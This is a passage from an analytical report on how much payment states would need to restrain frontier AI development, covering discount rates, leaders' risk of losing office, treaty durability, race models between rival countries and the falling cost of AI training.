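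People might also save to own more of the AI economy. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca simulates households that expect AI to take over human work and the income from that work to go to whoever is wealthy at the time. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before the technology arrives, compared with about 3 percent without this competition for wealth. Real rates near 2 percent suggest that few investors currently behave like these households. If many started to, a country's yields could rise quickly even if its government had not become less patient.

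### Counting the timeline only once

The discount rate should cover only the years before AGI, to avoid double counting. The prize is valued as of the date AGI arrives, so any later growth belongs in V. The chance of an AI catastrophe belongs in D, and the arrival date belongs in the timeline. This agrees with Freeman and Groom's first principle, that the rate should reflect only how far away a benefit is and how closely it rises and falls with society's prosperity. Everything else should go into the estimate of the benefit.

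This mistake can lead an analyst to underestimate the price of restraint. In the invented market above, investors see a 50 percent chance of AGI in ten years, and the thirty-year bond yields 3.9 percent. If AGI does arrive in ten years, the price of restraint for a close follower with a prize of 100 is 75 at the true pre-AGI rate of 2 percent. An analyst who used the bond yield would get 62, because that yield reflects the boom expected after AGI, and the prize arrives before the boom begins.

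Using shorter bonds helps, because if a bond matures before AGI is likely to arrive, its yield reflects little of the expected boom. But if investors think AGI could come within two or three years, the expected boom affects even ten-year yields. Using yields from before the recent progress in AI doesn't solve the problem, because central bank purchases distorted many of them.

An analyst can also check how yields change with maturity. From the British figures, the implied rate for years 10 to 30 is (30 × 2.2 − 10 × 1.7) ÷ 20, or about 2.5 percent. For years 30 to 40 it is (40 × 2.0 − 30 × 2.2) ÷ 10, or 1.4 percent. If investors confidently expected a lasting boom, the later rates should be far higher than the early ones. They aren't, so British yields probably need little adjustment for AGI timelines at present. The check is imperfect because demand from pension funds can hold down the longest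 yields.

Official rates have less of this problem. The British growth assumption of 1.5 percent is broadly in line with the last fifty years and with official long-run forecasts, so it contains almost no allowance for an AGI boom. The old 3.5 percent rate, however, included 1 percent for catastrophe, which according to Freeman and Groom covered extinction, individual deaths and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. An analyst who used that rate and also subtracted D could count some of the danger twice.

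AI may still be a valid reason to change the rate. If it raised growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent in the years before AGI, the Ramsey rule would add 1.25 percentage points because people would be getting richer faster. The analyst could use this higher rate for forecasts in which AI transforms the economy gradually, and the ordinary rate for those in which AGI arrives suddenly.

### A low, central and high rate for Britain

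The following steps give a range for the British government.

1. Find the risk-free rate. The Ramsey rule and the other evidence in the review give 2 percent, and real yields run from 1.7 to 2.2 percent.
2. Remove any AI boom. British yields show little sign of one, so no correction is needed.
3. Ignore the default premium unless the government is short of cash. Lenders do not seriously expect Britain to default, so this is zero.
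4. Add a premium for the risk of the prize. The estimates are 0.5 percent from social welfare, 1 percent from the review's compromise and 1.9 percent from financial markets.
5. Choose a separate rate for the danger avoided, here 1.5 percent, or 2 percent if the main fear is extinction.

The lowest yield and premium add up to 2.2 percent, and the highest add up to 4.1 percent. Rounded, the discount rates for the prize are 2 percent (low), 3 percent (central) and 4 percent (high). The table applies these rates to a prize of 100, using the catch-up rate estimated earlier for a rich middle power (k = 0.035). It leaves out saved costs and avoided danger.

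| AGI arrives in | Price at 2% | Price at 3% | Price at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 years | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| 25 years | 35 | 28 | 21 |

As with the close follower, the discount rate hardly matters if AGI is near. If AGI is twenty-five years away, the choice between 2 and 4 percent changes the price of restraint by two-thirds, so the rate should be chosen more carefully.

The range would be wider for China. Its official rate is twenty years old, it has no inflation-linked bonds to check the result against, and its future growth is more uncertain. The same method might give 4 percent with slow growth, 6 percent with moderate growth and 8 percent if officials still apply the old guidance. With AGI ten years away, those rates put the close follower's price at 62, 50 and 41.

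## Correcting for leaders who may lose office

An official discount rate describes how a state weighs the future, but the leaders who sign agreements usually hold office for only a few years. A president who must leave in 2029 may care little about a prize that arrives in 2032, especially if a rival would get the credit. A payer may therefore be bargaining with someone who discounts the future much more steeply than the state does.

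### The corrected rate

The exit hazard (h) is the yearly rate at which a leader loses office. It works like the catch-up rate. If it is constant, the chance that the leader is still in office after T years is e^(−hT). A hazard of 25 percent means a 22 percent chance of leaving within one year and a 63 percent chance within four.

For a leader who values only what happens in office, a future gain has to be discounted for the wait and then multiplied by the chance of still being there to enjoy it:

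V · e^(−rT) · e^(−hT) = V · e^(−(r + h)T)

The leader behaves as if the discount rate were r + h, which is 28 percent when r is 3 percent and h is 25 percent. At these rates, a prize of 100 six years away is worth 84 to the state and 19 to the leader.

The price of restraint falls too. For a close follower (k = 0.25) with AGI six years away, the state would ask for 65 and its leader for 14. These figures leave out saved costs and avoided danger. The leader's price also peaks at a shorter timeline, when AGI is about two and a half years away instead of nine for the state.

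The risk of losing office reduces the value of saved costs less than the value of the prize, because the savings begin at once. If the same follower is ten years from AGI and its programme costs 2 a year, the state's price is 51 after subtracting the savings. To the leader, the chance of the prize is worth about 6 and the savings about 7, so this leader would not fund the programme. A payer could get the leader to sign without payment, but the agreement would restrain only the leader's successors. Governments with short-lived leaders do fund long research programmes, which suggests that few real leaders are this short-sighted.

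### Estimating an exit hazard

The best starting point is the record of past leaders. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's Archigos dataset shows when and how each leader took and lost power. It originally covered 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and version 4.1 contains 3,409 spells in office.

A simple estimate of the hazard divides exits by total years served. If twenty comparable leaders served a total of 96 years and nineteen have left, the hazard is 19 ÷ 96, or about 20 percent a year. The leader still in office adds years but no exit, so leaving that leader out would make the estimate too high. The University of Rochester also offers a version of the data with one row for each leader in each year, which makes it easier to see whether the hazard changes with time in office.

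How to choose comparable leaders depends on the political system. The figures below are invented.

A constant annual hazard of losing office cannot represent a term-limited president, whose time in office ends on a known date. Suppose a president has three years left and cannot run again. During those years, the president can lose office only through death, resignation or removal, with a hazard of perhaps 2 percent a year. After that, the chance of being in office is zero.

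A coalition prime minister can fall at an election or between elections. Suppose the next election is two years away, the one after that is seven years away, and polls give the prime minister a 40 percent chance of surviving the first. Past coalitions in the country have broken up at a rate of 10 percent a year. The chance of still being in office after six years is then 0.4 × e^(−0.6), or 22 percent. The average hazard is −ln(s)/N, where s is that chance and N is the number of years, so here it is 25 percent a year.

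Election and term dates don't help predict when a long-serving autocrat will leave office, so the analyst can look at how much longer autocrats who had already lasted as long stayed in power, then adjust for age and health. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and few modern leaders are closely comparable, so any estimate for him will be rough. The example uses an assumed annual chance of 3 percent for death or incapacity and 2 percent for removal.

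The table shows what a prize of 100 is worth today to each leader, with r at 3 percent.

| Who is valuing the prize | In 2 years | In 6 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 94 | 84 | 74 |
| Term-limited president, three years left | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Coalition prime minister (h = 25%) | 57 | 19 | 6 |
| Long-serving autocrat (h = 5%) | 85 | 62 | 45 |

The average hazard of losing office is a poor guide near an election. If the next vote is two years away, a prize that arrived just before it would be worth 77 to the prime minister, while one that arrived just after would be worth only 31. An analyst who expects AGI soon should therefore use actual election dates instead of the average hazard.

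### Why a short tenure should matter

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts his theory of government from a puzzle in 1920s China. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything, but a bandit who stays takes only a part each year, because subjects who keep the rest will produce more for him to tax.

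This restraint on seizing assets disappears if the ruler expects to lose office soon. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. A frontier AI programme that may pay off in a decade is such an asset, and selling AI restraint is one way to get money for it now.

Olson thinks dynasties were popular partly because a king who cares about an heir plans further ahead. He concedes that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats, but in a secure democracy the courts keep enforcing contracts whoever governs. By this argument, a democratic leader may accept little in return for restraint, and the country may still keep the bargain after that leader leaves office.

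Olson treats the length of a ruler's tenure as given, whereas *Limited Autocracy* (Klick 2005) models rulers who can take less now to stay in power longer, so they partly choose their own exit hazard. If frontier AI would help an autocrat watch opponents, giving it up raises the hazard, and the autocrat should ask for more compensation than the formula gives. A cash payment could lower the hazard by keeping supporters loyal.

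Selectorate theory concerns how many supporters a leader has to please to stay in power. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) puts the necessary coalition at about half the vote in a system like the American one and perhaps 5 percent of the population in an oligarchy. Military and personal dictators need fewer supporters still. A payment of $1 billion comes to $1 million each for a thousand generals and officials, but only $100 each for ten million voters. Cash should therefore appeal more to a dictator, and widely shared benefits, such as cheap AI for hospitals, should appeal more to an elected leader.

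Coalition size also affects what successors want. If two leaders each drew their supporters at random, and each needed half the population, half of the second leader's coalition would have backed the first, compared with one in twenty in the oligarchy. Real coalitions are not random, but large ones are still more likely to overlap, and a new leader who depends on many of the same people has less reason to change course.

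Time horizons play a similar role in research on bargaining between states. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), whose cases include the rise of Imperial Germany, Edelstein argues that established powers often cooperate with a rising one because the benefits are immediate while the threat is distant and uncertain. A leader offered money for restraint faces much the same choice. Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport draw on psychological research showing that people judge distant actions by how desirable they are and near ones by how practical. A leader might therefore sincerely promise restraint from 2030 and then balk when the laboratories have to close.

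Some governments may barely discount the future. A government that believes it acts for an eternal nation or faith can refuse compromises that would suit a more short-sighted one. If a leadership sees frontier AI as part of its country's destiny, a high exit hazard will not make restraint easy for it to accept.

### What happens when leaders change

Evidence on public spending suggests that elections affect how leaders time long-term projects. *Now or later* (Gupta, Liu and Mulas-Granados, 2016) studied 67 democracies from 1975 to 2012. Growth in public investment peaked 28 months before an election, then fell by 0.7 percentage points a month. At that pace, growth would be about 20 percentage points lower by election day.

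This fits leaders who want projects finished in time for voters to see them, and who lose interest in starting new ones as the vote approaches. It doesn't show that they invest too little over the whole cycle. In an earlier version covering 80 democracies, Gupta and colleagues (2015) found that the peak came 21 to 25 months before an election and that investment rose less where more parties shared power. A coalition prime minister may therefore be less attached to a national AI programme than the leader of a single-party government.

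Treaties differ because the risk lies in what the next leader does. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined whether countries ended bilateral military alliances before their scheduled dates after a new leader came to power with the support of different domestic groups. Between 1919 and 2001, such changes were associated with early termination in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

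In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) extended the comparison to United Nations votes, economic sanctions and trade. Their data cover countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as consistent as non-democracies and often more so, except in trade, where both kinds of government tended to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

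An earlier study, McGillivray and Smith's *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (2004), reached a different result on trade. Trade stayed fairly constant in democracies whether or not the leader changed, but fell in autocracies after a change. The two studies may be compatible, since McGillivray and Smith looked at leadership changes in general, while Leeds and Mattes separated out those that brought new interests to power.

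A deal on AI restraint may behave more like trade than like an alliance. Mattes points out that trade has obvious winners and losers at home. Restraint would too, because AI companies would lose business while the treasury or some other group collected the payment. A party backed by those companies would have good reason to withdraw. The alliance results also have a selection problem, because democracies may mostly sign alliances that both main parties support. A payer that used cash to win over an unpopular government would not be getting an agreement with that kind of support.

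The record may also overstate how reliably today's democracies keep commitments after a change of leader. Mattes warns that polarisation can lead leaders to undo a predecessor's work for its own sake, and that weaker courts and legislatures make this easier. The United States announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization under both Trump administrations, and more recently announced plans to leave 66 international bodies (United Nations University, 2026).

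Withdrawing from a treaty carries a penalty, though perhaps not a decisive one. Schmidt studied treaties registered with the United Nations and found that other members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with a country in the seven years after it withdrew. A leader with a 25 percent annual exit hazard would expect to be in office for only 3.3 of those years, so a successor would bear part of this modest penalty.

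### How much leaders care about what comes after

A leader who values nothing beyond the last day in office is an extreme case. Most have a party, a country and a reputation to think about. The formula can allow for this with a weight (w), the share of a gain's value that the leader still counts if it arrives after leaving:

V · e^(−rT) · [e^(−hT) + w · (1 − e^(−hT))]

If a prize of 100 is six years away, r is 3 percent and h is 25 percent, the prize is worth 19 when w is 0, 51 when w is 0.5 and 84 when w is 1. Nobody has measured w for AI, so an analyst should give a range and look for evidence on which end is closer to the true value.

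A prime minister whose party will probably stay in power has reason to care about the next decade even if a colleague takes over the job. In the model in *The dynamics of public investment under persistent electoral advantage*, the party more likely to win elections is less short-sighted and spends a larger share of revenue on productive investment. For a dominant party, the analyst could set h to the party's chance of losing power instead of the leader's.

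Officials and courts lengthen time horizons by making policy harder to change. Mattes gives the example of Rodrigo Duterte, who as president wanted to move the Philippines away from the United States and towards China. He largely failed, partly because the American alliance was so ingrained in the bureaucracy. In South Africa, judges ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court, and the country is still a member. If the defence ministry strongly supports a frontier AI programme, a president may be unable to sell restraint at the price they would personally accept.

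Concern for legacy can raise or lower the price. A leader who hopes to be remembered for building national AI will give more weight to the prize (V), while one who wants credit for preventing a catastrophe will give more weight to the danger avoided (D).

Autocrats have longer horizons on average, but fear of a coup can shorten them suddenly. If the hazard for the autocrat in the table rose to 50 percent for a year and then returned to 5 percent, the value of a prize six years away would fall from 62 to 39. What happens to a leader after a coup also matters, and the data from Goemans and colleagues include each leader's fate a year after losing office. An autocrat who expects prison or death has little reason to value anything that comes later, so w may be close to zero even though h is usually low.

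### Cheap restraint and the successor's bill

Leaders who may soon lose office will accept a low price for restraint if they are paid up front. In the earlier example of a close follower with AGI six years away, the state's price was 65 and the leader's was 14, so the leader would accept an offer of 20 at signing.

Suppose a successor with the same exit hazard takes over four years later, when AGI is two years away and the 20 is gone. If the idle years have not reduced the country's catch-up rate, restarting the programme is worth 37 to the state and 22 to the new leader. The successor, who has received nothing, would therefore want 22 to keep the programme idle, which is more than the first leader needed to stop it. The payer has to pay again or the agreement will collapse.

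Governments have regretted investment treaties in this way. Huikuri (2023) describes how governments signed them enthusiastically to attract foreign money, and how many learned the cost only when investors claimed compensation, sometimes in the billions of dollars.

Elections can also distort a treaty's terms. In the model in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020), incumbents who face re-election negotiate environmental treaties that promise too much and may never be fully carried out. A signed treaty may not even be ratified. Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, expects ratification to become less likely when a leader who supported a treaty is replaced by a leader with different backers.

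Some leaders may want to bind their successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model governments that want future governments to protect the environment but prefer to put off the cost themselves. Such governments favor a treaty whose duties start later, especially when power changes hands often. When leaders weigh the future and the present consistently, at most three countries join a demanding treaty. The maximum rises to eight if leaders give all future periods only 80 percent of their normal weight and pollution harms any other country a tenth as much as it harms the polluter.

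This probably helps less with AI. If pollution harms every country equally, the model's maximum stays at three countries, no matter how biased leaders are towards the present. An AI catastrophe would be closer to that case, so bringing in more countries might still require payment. The effect could be stronger for harms that stay mostly at home, such as sudden job losses. A strong bias also undermines compliance, because leaders give little weight to later punishment for breaking a treaty.

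A payer should therefore use the leader's price to predict who will sign and the state's price to judge whether the agreement can last. It should also ask for the legislature's approval and, if possible, the opposition's support. Spreading out the payments gives successors a share, but equal instalments may not be enough. In the example, 5 a year for six years is worth just over 14 to the first leader. The successor who takes office after four years would have 10 left to collect, less than half of the 22 needed.

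The payer's own leader may be just as short-sighted. Suppose a prime minister with a 25 percent exit hazard promises 100 in six years to an autocrat with a hazard of 5 percent. The promise is worth 62 to the autocrat, but the prime minister sees it as a cost of only 19. Both leaders would be happy to postpone the payment, and the payer's next government would have to make it. A careful autocrat would value the promise at less than 62, because that government might refuse to pay.

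## Calculating the price under competing forecasts

This section applies the price formula to three imagined latecomers, using the inputs from the preceding sections. Each has a catch-up rate (k) of 0.1 and a prize of 100. The first state is patient and discounts at 3 percent. The second is deep in debt and discounts at 10 percent. The third also discounts at 3 percent, but its leader discounts at 28 percent because the leader has a 25 percent exit hazard and ignores everything that happens after leaving office.

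The table gives the price of restraint. Like the earlier examples, it is an illustration and leaves out saved costs and avoided danger.

| Who sets the price | AGI in 1 year | AGI in 6 years | AGI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient state (3%) | 9 | 38 | 44 |
| Indebted state (10%) | 9 | 25 | 8 |
| Leader (28%) | 7 | 8 | 0 |

For the patient state with AGI six years away, the calculation is 100 × e^(−0.18) × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or 100 × 0.835 × 0.451, which comes to 38. The last factor, the chance of catching up, is the same in all three rows. The rows differ because six years of discounting reduces a prize of 100 to 84 for the patient state, 55 for the indebted one and 19 for the leader.

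If AGI is a year away, all three ask for about the same price, because each has less than a 10 percent chance of catching up and discounting has little time to reduce the value of the prize. If AGI is 24 years away, the chance of catching up is 91 percent, but the prize is worth only 9 today to the indebted state and about 0.1 to the leader.

The indebted state's price peaks at 25, when it expects AGI in about seven years. The patient state's price peaks at 50 and the leader's at 11. A payer who knows the recipient's discount rate and catch-up rate but not its timeline can use the peak as an upper limit. An offer of 25 would satisfy the indebted state whatever date it expected, though it would be three times the state's price if that date were 24 years away.

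### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, first doubling k and then halving the discount rate.

| Who sets the price | AGI in | Original price | k doubled | Discount rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient state | 1 year | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| | 6 years | 38 | 58 | 41 |
| | 24 years | 44 | 48 | 63 |
| Indebted state | 1 year | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| | 6 years | 25 | 38 | 33 |
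| | 24 years | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| Leader | 1 year | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| | 6 years | 8 | 13 | 19 |
| | 24 years | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The catch-up rate matters more before the price peaks, and the discount rate matters more afterward. An analyst can therefore find the peak first and then decide which rate to study more closely. The patient state's price peaks at about 15 years, so if AGI is near, the analyst would study chips and laboratories to estimate the catch-up rate. If the patient state were a rich middle power with a catch-up rate (k) of 0.035, its prices would be 3, 16 and 28 instead of 9, 38 and 44.

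On a long timeline, the indebted state's price depends most on how long its debts will last. If its discount rate fell to 3 percent after three years, it would ask for 36 instead of 8 with AGI 24 years away. The leader's price depends most on how much the leader values the future after leaving office. A leader who gave that future half its normal weight would ask for 8, 23 and 22.

An error in the prize itself always carries straight through. If V is 20 percent too high, so is the price.

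### Using a distribution instead of a date

The next table prices restraint for the patient state using the combined forecast worked out earlier, which has a median of about 2035. It assumes AGI arrives in the middle of each period and counts years from the end of 2026.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Years away | Price | Probability × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 12% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
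| 2028–2030 | 18% | 2.5 | 21 | 3.7 |
| 2031–2035 | 21% | 6.5 | 39 | 8.3 |
| 2036–2050 | 21% | 16.5 | 49 | 10.3 |
| 2051–2065 | 9% | 31.5 | 37 | 3.3 |
| 2066–2100 | 9% | 56.5 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Later or never | 10% | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **28** |

Using only the median date, nine years away, would give a price of 45. That is far too high, because the median is close to the date when the price peaks, and much of the probability lies at dates when the price is lower. For the indebted state, the price is 13 using the full distribution and 24 using only the median date. The leader's price hardly changes (4 instead of 5).

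### Turning units into money

Before anyone can make an offer, the prize of 100 has to be converted into a sum of money. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, provides a starting point. It reports forecasts of the American economy collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One set of questions assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

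The median economist expects annual growth of 3.5 percent in 2045–49 if AI progresses rapidly, and 2.5 percent without that assumption. With rapid progress, the American economy would be 25 percent larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. A country that abstained from developing AI would give up only part of this $11 trillion difference, because it could still buy foreign AI.

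Another survey question is more relevant to what a single national programme might add to growth. It describes a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the federal government spends 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure, or about $120 billion in 2025. The median economist thinks this would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, or 0.3 points under rapid progress.

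Suppose a country has an economy of $1 trillion and its own frontier programme would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth for ten years after AGI arrives. The extra output would be $2 billion in the first year and about $20 billion in the tenth. Discounted at 3 percent to the date AGI arrives, the prize is about $90 billion, so one unit is worth $0.9 billion. The patient state's price of 38 units is then about $34 billion today. If the programme added a full percentage point, which is the gap between the economists' two forecasts, the prize would be about $460 billion and the price about $170 billion.

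Even this fivefold range is probably too narrow. The ten-year figure is a guess, and the Manhattan Project question concerns a country that already leads in AI. The calculation also leaves out military advantage, which may be most of what a government wants. The economists were also very unsure. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth, assuming rapid progress, were 1 and 7 percent. The AI experts' median forecast was 5.3 percent, 2.3 points above what they expected without assuming rapid progress.

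Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. Two finance ministries could therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still value it very differently, so a more certain date wouldn't settle the price of restraint.

### Adding the payer's forecast

Suppose the payer discounts at 3 percent. The most it would pay is the loss it would suffer if the recipient reached the frontier, discounted over the payer's own timeline and multiplied by the chance that the recipient catches up. This is the same formula with the payer's loss in place of the recipient's prize.

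Now suppose the payer expects AGI in six years and would lose 60, so it would pay up to 23. If the indebted state also expected AGI in six years, it would ask for 25 and there would be no deal. But if it expects AGI in 24 years, it asks for only 8. The difference in forecasts then makes a deal possible, because any payment between 8 and 23 leaves both sides better off by their own estimates.

The same difference in forecasts can also prevent a deal. Suppose the payer would lose 110 and so would pay at most 41, and the recipient is the patient state. If both expected AGI in six years, the recipient would ask for 38 and they could agree. If the recipient instead expects AGI in 24 years, it asks for 44, which is more than the payer will give. The extra 18 years roughly double the recipient's chance of catching up, and its discount rate is too low for the longer wait to offset that increase.

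So a payer with a short timeline shouldn't always try to win the recipient over to it. Persuading the indebted state would raise its price from 8 to 25 and destroy the deal, while persuading the patient one would make a deal possible. Of course, the indebted state may change its mind anyway after it has signed. (A contract can also make use of the disagreement, by letting payments depend on how AI progresses.)

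Either side may also delay, hoping the other will change its forecast. In the second case, the payer might expect the recipient to adopt a forecast of six years and ask for 38, while the recipient might expect the payer to adopt a forecast of 24 years and offer up to 49. Both would then have a reason to wait, though at most one of them can be right.

Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* models bargaining of this kind. Each side is optimistic about its own bargaining power, and both learn as the talks go on. If they expect to learn slowly enough, they settle at once, so optimism alone does not cause long delays. If they expect to learn quickly, each waits for events to prove it right, and they settle once learning slows down. The delay can be very long if both sides are patient. The model measures bargaining power by how often each side gets to make an offer, but Yildiz argues that the same reasoning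 applies to optimism about what each side would get without a deal.

Talks on AI restraint seem especially vulnerable to this. New evidence about timelines arrives every few months, so each government can hope that the next model will settle the argument in its favour. *Bargaining with Optimism* (2011), Yildiz's review of this research, adds that optimistic parties facing a nearby deadline tend to put off agreement until just before it. For a latecomer, the deadline is when the catch-up window closes. Nobody knows that date, so governments that wait until the last moment could miss it.

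### Danger and first-mover advantage in RAND's model

The price also depends on how dangerous a government thinks AGI is and how much it thinks the first country to build it would gain. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues offers a way to test both. It assumes that exactly one of two identical countries will build AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a one-half chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls from one-half to x. Any acceleration causes the same expected harm, c, to both countries.

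With A as the payoff for being first and B as the payoff for being second, each country accelerates whatever its rival does if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries can settle on either pace. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they share an understanding of the danger and can check each other's behaviour.

The payoffs also imply a price for caution, the payment that would leave a country no better off accelerating than being careful. All the numbers in the table, including the value of 0.3 for x, are invented.

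| First-mover advantage (A − B) | Shared harm (c) | Payment if the rival is careful | Payment if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | −10 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 200 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A larger first-mover advantage raises the price in every case. Greater danger lowers it only if the rival is careful, because an accelerating rival exposes both countries to the harm anyway. These prices are for developing AGI cautiously. A country that closed its AGI programme would have no chance of being first, so with an advantage of 100 and an accelerating rival, its price would rise from 20 to 50.

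The many-round version of the model also implies a price, calculated here from the first row of the table on the assumption that both paces earn the same returns before AGI. If there is a 5 percent chance of AGI in each round, a payment of 0.8 per round is enough to keep a country careful when its rival is careful. If the chance is 50 percent, the payment has to be 15.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger, which they list as a limitation of the model. Suppose instead that one country puts the harm at 30 and the other at 5, with a first-mover advantage of 100. The worried country would be careful without payment if its rival were careful too, but the sceptical country would need a payment of 15. If nobody pays the sceptical country, it accelerates, and the worried country then does best to accelerate too. But the worried country values mutual caution at 30,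 so it could afford to pay the sceptical country the 15.

The catastrophe threshold for a mutual pause also depends on whether one country is ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the threshold is 1.6 for evenly matched rivals. If one side has a 73 percent chance of winning, its threshold falls to 0.4 and the other side's rises to 2.8. Giving the loser 30 percent of the value of winning would help by halving the threshold for evenly matched rivals to 0.8.

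Tan also finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to rush. If the loser is promised a quarter of the prize, AGI must be twice as valuable to make rushing to deploy it first worthwhile, and promising half removes the incentive.

How likely a catastrophe must be to make a mutual pause stable depends on how bad it would be. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates this threshold for two rivals deciding whether to build superintelligence. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because neither rival loses it if both pause.

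Fear of AI can even raise the price of restraint. Tan notes that a country which trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to build AGI first. If it thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 percent, and a catastrophe would cost it 200, going first is worth an extra 20 (10 percent of 200). A payer that warned such a government about AI's dangers could therefore make its restraint more expensive, unless the rival was stopping too.

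Rivals may also attack each other's programmes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation produces the most growth, but in the one-round version each country does best to sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding risks to the model that accumulate as AI advances could make cooperation possible. A state that expects sabotage should ask for less in return for restraint, since its programme is less likely to succeed.

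### Common mistakes

Analysts sometimes mix nominal and real discount rates. With inflation at 2 percent, a real rate of 3 percent corresponds to a nominal rate of about 5 percent. If an analyst states the prize in today's money but discounts it at the nominal rate, the patient state's price with AGI 24 years away comes out at 27 instead of 44. With AGI a year away, the mistake makes almost no difference, so a test on a short timeline won't reveal it.

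Another mistake is to use experts' forecasts for a government that doesn't share them. The expert panel described earlier has an overall median of about 2057, while the American security practitioners' median is 2032. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the price is 4 using the first date and 25 using the second. If the indebted state's officials share the practitioners' forecast, an offer based on the expert panel would seem insultingly low to them.

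The price also changes over time. If the patient state shortened its forecast from six years to four, a revision as large as Lifland's in 2026, its price would fall from 38 to 29. Even if the state kept expecting AGI in the same year, AGI would be only five years away after twelve months, and the price would have fallen from 38 to 34. Every estimate should therefore include its date and the forecast behind it.

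## Tracking the temptation to renege as AI gets cheaper

A price that persuades a state to sign an agreement may not be enough to keep the state in it. That depends on what the state could gain by reneging, that is, by breaking or leaving the agreement after taking some of its benefits. This gain changes every year, partly because AI gets cheaper.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The cost of matching a fixed level of AI capability falls over time. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a slightly better model for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

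Staying at the frontier gets more expensive because the frontier keeps moving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training runs get 3.5 times as expensive every year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A joint pause stops the frontier from moving while AI keeps getting cheaper. A country that put off its frontier programme for a year would then have to spend less to catch up, whereas before the pause it would have had to spend more. A pause can therefore make frontier AI affordable for states that could never have paid for it in a race.

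Falling costs mainly threaten joint pauses. Under an abstention deal, the leading states keep developing AI, so returning to the frontier keeps getting more expensive for the state that stopped. That state could cheaply build the AI it originally gave up, but that AI would no longer be at the frontier.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

AI is getting cheaper partly because of hardware. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A year of slow growth is therefore weak evidence that hardware has stopped improving.

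The rest comes from better algorithms and data, which reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of 3. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10, with an 80 percent chance of it being between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate of about 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

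Past rates of algorithmic progress may overstate how fast algorithms would improve during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from developers using more computing power each year, and a pause that held training runs at a fixed size would slow further progress. The evidence is limited, though, because the paper extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large, as Epoch AI points out.

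Distillation from stronger models is another source of savings. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the computing power. A follower could still use distillation to match a frozen frontier, but it would help much less in passing the frontier, because there would be no stronger model to copy. The higher estimates therefore apply to a state that wants to catch up, and the lower ones to a state that wants to get ahead.

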